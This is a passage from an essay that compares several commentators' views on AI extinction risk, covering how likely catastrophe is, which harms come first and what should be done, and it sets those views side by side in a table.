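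By September 2026 Mudd was asking why people find extinction so hard to take seriously. She drew on Günther Anders, a philosopher who wrote after Hiroshima about a "Promethean gap" between what humans can produce and what they can imagine. A photographer can record the destruction of a city but not the extinction of humanity, so people may know that extinction is possible without feeling that it matters. This would help explain public indifference if the danger is real, but it doesn't show that the danger is real, because people are also unmoved by imaginary threats.

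Yoshua Bengio, who signed the 2023 extinction statement, told New Humanist that public awareness is "one of the most important factors" in managing catastrophic risk. In an October 2026 post, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, he urged safety-minded staff to quit the leading laboratories.

The table sets these positions side by side, with blanks where a person has no clearly stated view.

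| | How likely is catastrophe? | Which harms come first? | What should be done? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baggini | | | Perhaps give some future AI rights as a precaution; treat most forecasts sceptically |
| Ball | Calls the fears "apocalyptic fantasies" | Fraud, child abuse images, copyright violations, deepfakes | Legislate urgently on present dangers; challenge the industry's account |
| Malik | Calls the fears "fantasy" | Surveillance, disinformation, false matches | Hold people responsible; regulate collectively |
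| Mudd | Gives no figure, but says the threats may be grave | Loss of human learning (her earlier column) | |
| Dennett | Dismissed a takeover by conscious AI | Counterfeit people and the loss of trust | Pass new laws |
| Bengio | Takes the risk of extinction seriously | Extinction, as a global priority | Raise public awareness; leave the leading laboratories |
| Hubinger | Above 10% within a decade; low for current models | | |

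Baggini comes closest to Ball on probability estimates. His complaint about Chalmers's estimates resembles Ball's complaint about Hubinger's, and both men distrust grand promises from technologists. But Ball treats the lack of a sound estimate as a reason to turn to other problems, while Baggini thought people should take the possibility seriously in the two cases where he faced that kind of uncertainty, virtual worlds and the rights of machines. He has not said whether he would treat extinction the same way.
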